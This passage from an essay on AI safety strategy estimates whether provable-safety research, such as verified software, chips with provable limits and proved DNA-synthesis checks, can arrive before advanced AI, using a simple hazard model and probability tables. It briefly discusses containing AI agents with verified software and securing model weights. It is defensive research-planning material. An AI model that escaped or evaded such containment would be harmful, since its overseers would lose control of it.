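The forecasts are also unstable. Between about January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Such a date will probably move several more times during a ten-year research programme planned around it.

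### A deadline for each payoff

The deadline for a safety tool may differ from the forecast date for AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several events that people tend to treat as one, including AI taking over AI research, AI having some effect on the physical world, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Each fallback payoff has to arrive before a different event.

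Hardened software is needed before AI-driven attacks peak, which could be well before AGI. Kanchwala mentions a report that Hassabis expects a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards. Software that arrives later still has some value, because each verified component can still prevent some of the damage from later attacks.

Hardened software may also help after very capable AI exists. Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during development. Verified software could help protect the computers that hold these models and secrets. It could also help contain AI agents, but for that it should be ready before AI takes over AI research, which leaves about a year on the AI Futures Project's forecast.

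Chips with limits on their use would have to go on sale well before the limits are needed, because old chips without them stay in use. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, nobody retires old chips, and every new chip has the limits from a certain date. One year later, half of the capacity is still unrestricted, and three years later an eighth is. If a treaty required seven eighths of capacity to be under control, every new chip would need the limits starting three years before the treaty took effect.

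DNA synthesizers need proved checks by the time AI can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Machines already in use pose the same problem here, although a software update might fix some of them. Verified controllers for power grids have the loosest deadline, because a grid operator benefits from a safe controller whenever it arrives.

A payoff can also be worth postponing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks which challenges people can leave to a superintelligence that shares human aims, and which arise before it exists or can only be addressed before then. By that test, a better mathematical framework for world models could wait if a trustworthy AI would later produce it in a week, unless people needed the framework to make the AI trustworthy.

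### The chance of arriving in time

A simple model gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose the deadline has a median of five years and a constant yearly hazard, which means that as long as it has not passed, the chance that it passes in the next year is always the same. The chance that it is still ahead is then a half after five years, a quarter after ten and an eighth after fifteen. A payoff that needs r more years therefore arrives in time with probability

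P = 2^(−r/5)

The yearly chance that advanced AI arrives is 1 − 2^(−1/5), or about 13%. A payoff that takes 17 years, the average in Redwine and Riddle's study, has a 9% chance of arriving in time. If AI makes research ten times as fast but adoption takes as long as before, the payoff takes 8.5 years and has a 31% chance. A payoff that takes two years has a 76% chance.

With a median of m years, the formula becomes 2^(−r/m). The table compares four medians. The one-year median roughly matches the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that can automate all white-collar work. The 2.5-year figure comes from treating Hassabis's range as a median, and the 14-year figure comes from taking Erdil's 2040 as the deadline.

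| Years the payoff still needs | Median 1 year | Median 2.5 years | Median 5 years | Median 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 76% | 87% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 57% | 76% | 91% |
| 8.5 | 0.3% | 9% | 31% | 66% |
| 17 | below 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% | 43% |

How far along a payoff is now affects the result about as much as the choice of forecast. The next table uses the five-year median again. It uses the full 17 years for proposals and 7.5 years for tools that already work, which is how long developed technologies took to become widely available. For existing verified components, it uses an assumed two years, based on the one year that verified cryptography took to reach Firefox and the three that NIO needed for its car. The last two columns show the results if research were ten times as fast and adoption twice as fast.

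| Payoff | Years needed at the old pace | Chance | Years needed with faster research and adoption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with provable limits, proved DNA checks | 17 | 9% | 4.7 | 52% |
| Verification of small neural networks | 7.5 | 35% | 3.8 | 59% |
| Wider use of existing verified components | 2 | 76% | 1 | 87% |

Acceleration helps the proposals most because they have the most years left to save. But the 52% depends on adoption speeding up, which nobody has yet observed. Even 17 years may be too short an estimate for the chips and DNA checks, since that average includes only technologies that succeeded.

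### What the formula leaves out

Slow payoffs depend on the long tail that the constant hazard gives the deadline. If the deadline were equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, its median would still be five years. A payoff that needs two years would have an 80% chance of arriving in time, about the same as under the constant hazard. One that needs 8.5 years would have a 15% chance instead of 31%, and one that needs 17 years would have no chance.

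The formula also treats r as known. Suppose a payoff is equally likely to need two years or 15, which averages 8.5. Its chance of arriving in time is the average of 76% and 12.5%, or 44%, compared with 31% for a payoff certain to need 8.5 years. Research with a small chance of a very quick result can therefore be more likely to pay off in time than its average duration suggests.

Some payoffs will never arrive, so the result should be multiplied by the chance that the idea works. If half of all proposals for restricted chips are impractical, 9% becomes less than 5%. The formula also leaves out the value of partial success, such as hardening only a few power companies.

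Deliberately slowing AI development would give the research more time to pay off, and the forecasts of Christiano and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody does this. Doubling the median time to advanced AI from five years to ten would raise the chance that a 17-year payoff arrives in time from 9% to 31%, as much as a tenfold speed-up of research would. Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe systems, supported calls for a pause but expected a short one at best. He argued that a pause would have lasting value only if people used the extra time, and he wanted them to use it to work out how to put provable safety into practice.

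### No decades to spare

Some critics think provable AI safety would need decades to get its definitions right, and so cannot be ready in time. In an online discussion with Omohundro in 2024, one critic pointed to provable security, the branch of cryptography that proves encryption schemes safe. Even after decades of practice, researchers there often find that a published proof is wrong, or that its definition of security leaves out a real attack. The critic expected proofs about general AI to be much harder, and thought researchers would not have decades to refine their techniques and formalizations.

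This objection is strong for proposals that need new definitions, such as what makes a DNA sequence harmful, but weaker for hardened software. Programmers have long agreed on what it means to read beyond the end of an array, so proving that a program never does this requires no new theory of safety.

Another participant accepted that AI would do most of the proving but still thought the full plan would take at least 5–10 years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Programmers would have to change their habits, and owners would have to replace much of their infrastructure, some of it physical. If the median deadline is five years away, a five-year effort has a 50% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year effort has a 25% chance. With Hassabis's dates, those chances fall to 25% and 6%.

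Omohundro replies that the slow history of formal methods is a poor guide because both the need for proofs and the technology for producing them are changing fast. In his view, attackers will soon have far more capable AI, which will make unproved systems too dangerous to keep. He argues that the same progress in AI will make proofs easy to produce, and that programmers won't have to learn formal methods because they can ask an AI for verified code. He admits that people's reactions are the biggest unknown, and suspects that the big changes will come only after AI has caused disasters.

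Events have since supported the technical half of his reply. In 2024 he and Ben Goldhaber wrote that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. The proofs of 2026 exceeded that expectation. He and Goldhaber also sketched a hopeful scenario for 2025, in which a model for writing verified software would spread widely and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. That did not happen. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, still found vulnerabilities in Firefox.

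A bet from the same discussion tests the practical half. One project on Omohundro and Goldhaber's list was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had called formal verification overrated, offered odds of up to ten to one that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026. A researcher who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted, and they agreed that at least three copies of the lock had to exist for him to win. The researcher later put his chance of winning below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. This is only one project, but it was already in trouble before anyone had attempted the proof.

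### The research as a hedge

A third view is that slow research on provable safety is a hedge that helps mainly if advanced AI comes later than expected. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A funder's projects should avoid both problems as a group, though no single project has to.

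The hedge is worth more than the five-year calculation suggests, because uncertainty about timelines favours slow research even when the typical forecast is short. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to the one-year and 14-year medians in the table. The combined median is about 2.9 years, which is shorter than five. Yet the chance that a 17-year payoff arrives in time rises from 9% to 22%, because half the weight is on a forecast in which advanced AI is probably a long way off. The chance for a two-year payoff falls from 76% to 58%.

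Almost all of the 22% comes from the 14-year median. Such a hedge helps a funder who takes Erdil's forecast seriously a lot, but not one who is confident that advanced AI will arrive by 2029.

### Do short timelines bring short lags?

The arrival-in-time formula also assumes that the deadline and the payoff's remaining time are independent. Supporters of provable safety doubt this, because the same AI progress that brings the deadline closer could also shorten the remaining time. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark predicts that AI will revolutionize formal verification and automatic programming, which would make his own plan more feasible. He also conjectures that as a neural network becomes more intelligent, it can turn a larger share of what it has learned into provably safe code. If so, the tools would improve fastest as the deadline approached.

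In the formula, the chance of arriving in time depends only on the ratio r/m, so if AI brings the deadline seven times closer and also makes the payoff arrive seven times as fast, the odds stay the same. The next table compares a slow case with two fast ones. Research is ten times as fast in both fast cases, but adoption speeds up in only one.

| Case | Median deadline | Years the payoff needs | Chance of arriving in time |
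|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes late and nothing speeds up | 14 years | 17 | 43% |
| AI comes soon and only research speeds up | 2 years | 8.5 | 5% |
| AI comes soon and adoption is also five times as fast | 2 years | 2.5 | 42% |

If advanced AI comes soon, the lag before research reaches industry will therefore be short only if adoption speeds up almost as much as AI development does. If only the proofs get faster, the research is much less likely to pay off in time than it would be if AI developed slowly.

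Adoption may not keep up with advances in AI. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that markets, institutions and technical safety work all take time to adapt, and uses aviation as an example. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, but reaching that rate took decades, even though everyone involved wanted flights to be safe. Part of that time went into learning from accidents, which better proofs would not have replaced.

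Programming has the same problem on a smaller scale. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an October report on a study in which AI coding agents produced more code, but companies did not finish more software, because people still had to review the code. A proof can replace some of that review, but people still have to review the specification.

The delay also depends on who has to adopt the tool. A few AI companies could install verified containment software on their own computers without asking a regulator or persuading millions of customers, and they have the best AI to help them do it. A fivefold speed-up of adoption is plausible for them. A chip maker, by contrast, has to design a chip, manufacture it and sell it to reluctant buyers, and the old chips keep running in the meantime.

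AI became very good at writing proofs before it could replace human AI researchers, which gives people some time to use it for verification. If the AI Futures Project is right, they will have about a year or two. That is enough time to replace parts of a browser or harden a data centre, but probably not enough to certify a new aircraft controller.

### Near-finished tools or new foundations?

People who expect advanced AI very soon should fund tools that are nearly finished. If their median estimate is five years away, a payoff that takes two years is eight times as likely to arrive in time as one that takes 17. New foundational work with a 17-year payoff would therefore have to be worth eight times as much per pound to be an equally good investment. For the funder who gives equal weight to the one-year and 14-year medians, it would have to be worth only 2.7 times as much.

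These ratios assume that the payoff wouldn't happen without the money. Companies already pay for verified software, so a grant may only make it arrive sooner. Shortening the wait for a payoff from three years to two raises its chance of arriving in time from 66% to 76%. Shortening the wait for restricted chips from 17 years to 8.5 raises their chance from 9% to 31%. A small grant could save the one year, but halving the wait for chips might take a large programme and many cooperative companies.

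Omohundro and Goldhaber, by contrast, advised against large efforts to build systems with the tools of 2024, because a team might spend a year on verified industrial software that a later AI could produce in an afternoon from a good specification. They preferred to fund libraries of specifications, formal models of engineering and small demonstration networks that governments could copy after a disaster. The Ariane 5 explosion is a partial precedent. Alain Deutsch's prototype quickly became a product afterwards, but Airbus was much slower to put a sound analyser into use.

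People who see the research as a hedge would split the money between near-finished tools, in case advanced AI comes soon, and new foundations, in case it comes late. They would adjust the split as forecasts change. A grant for foundations is also less risky if it produces something useful along the way. ARIA's planned interface for checking specifications is a good candidate, since people could use it with existing proof tools within a few years, even if the general theory behind it takes until the 2040s.
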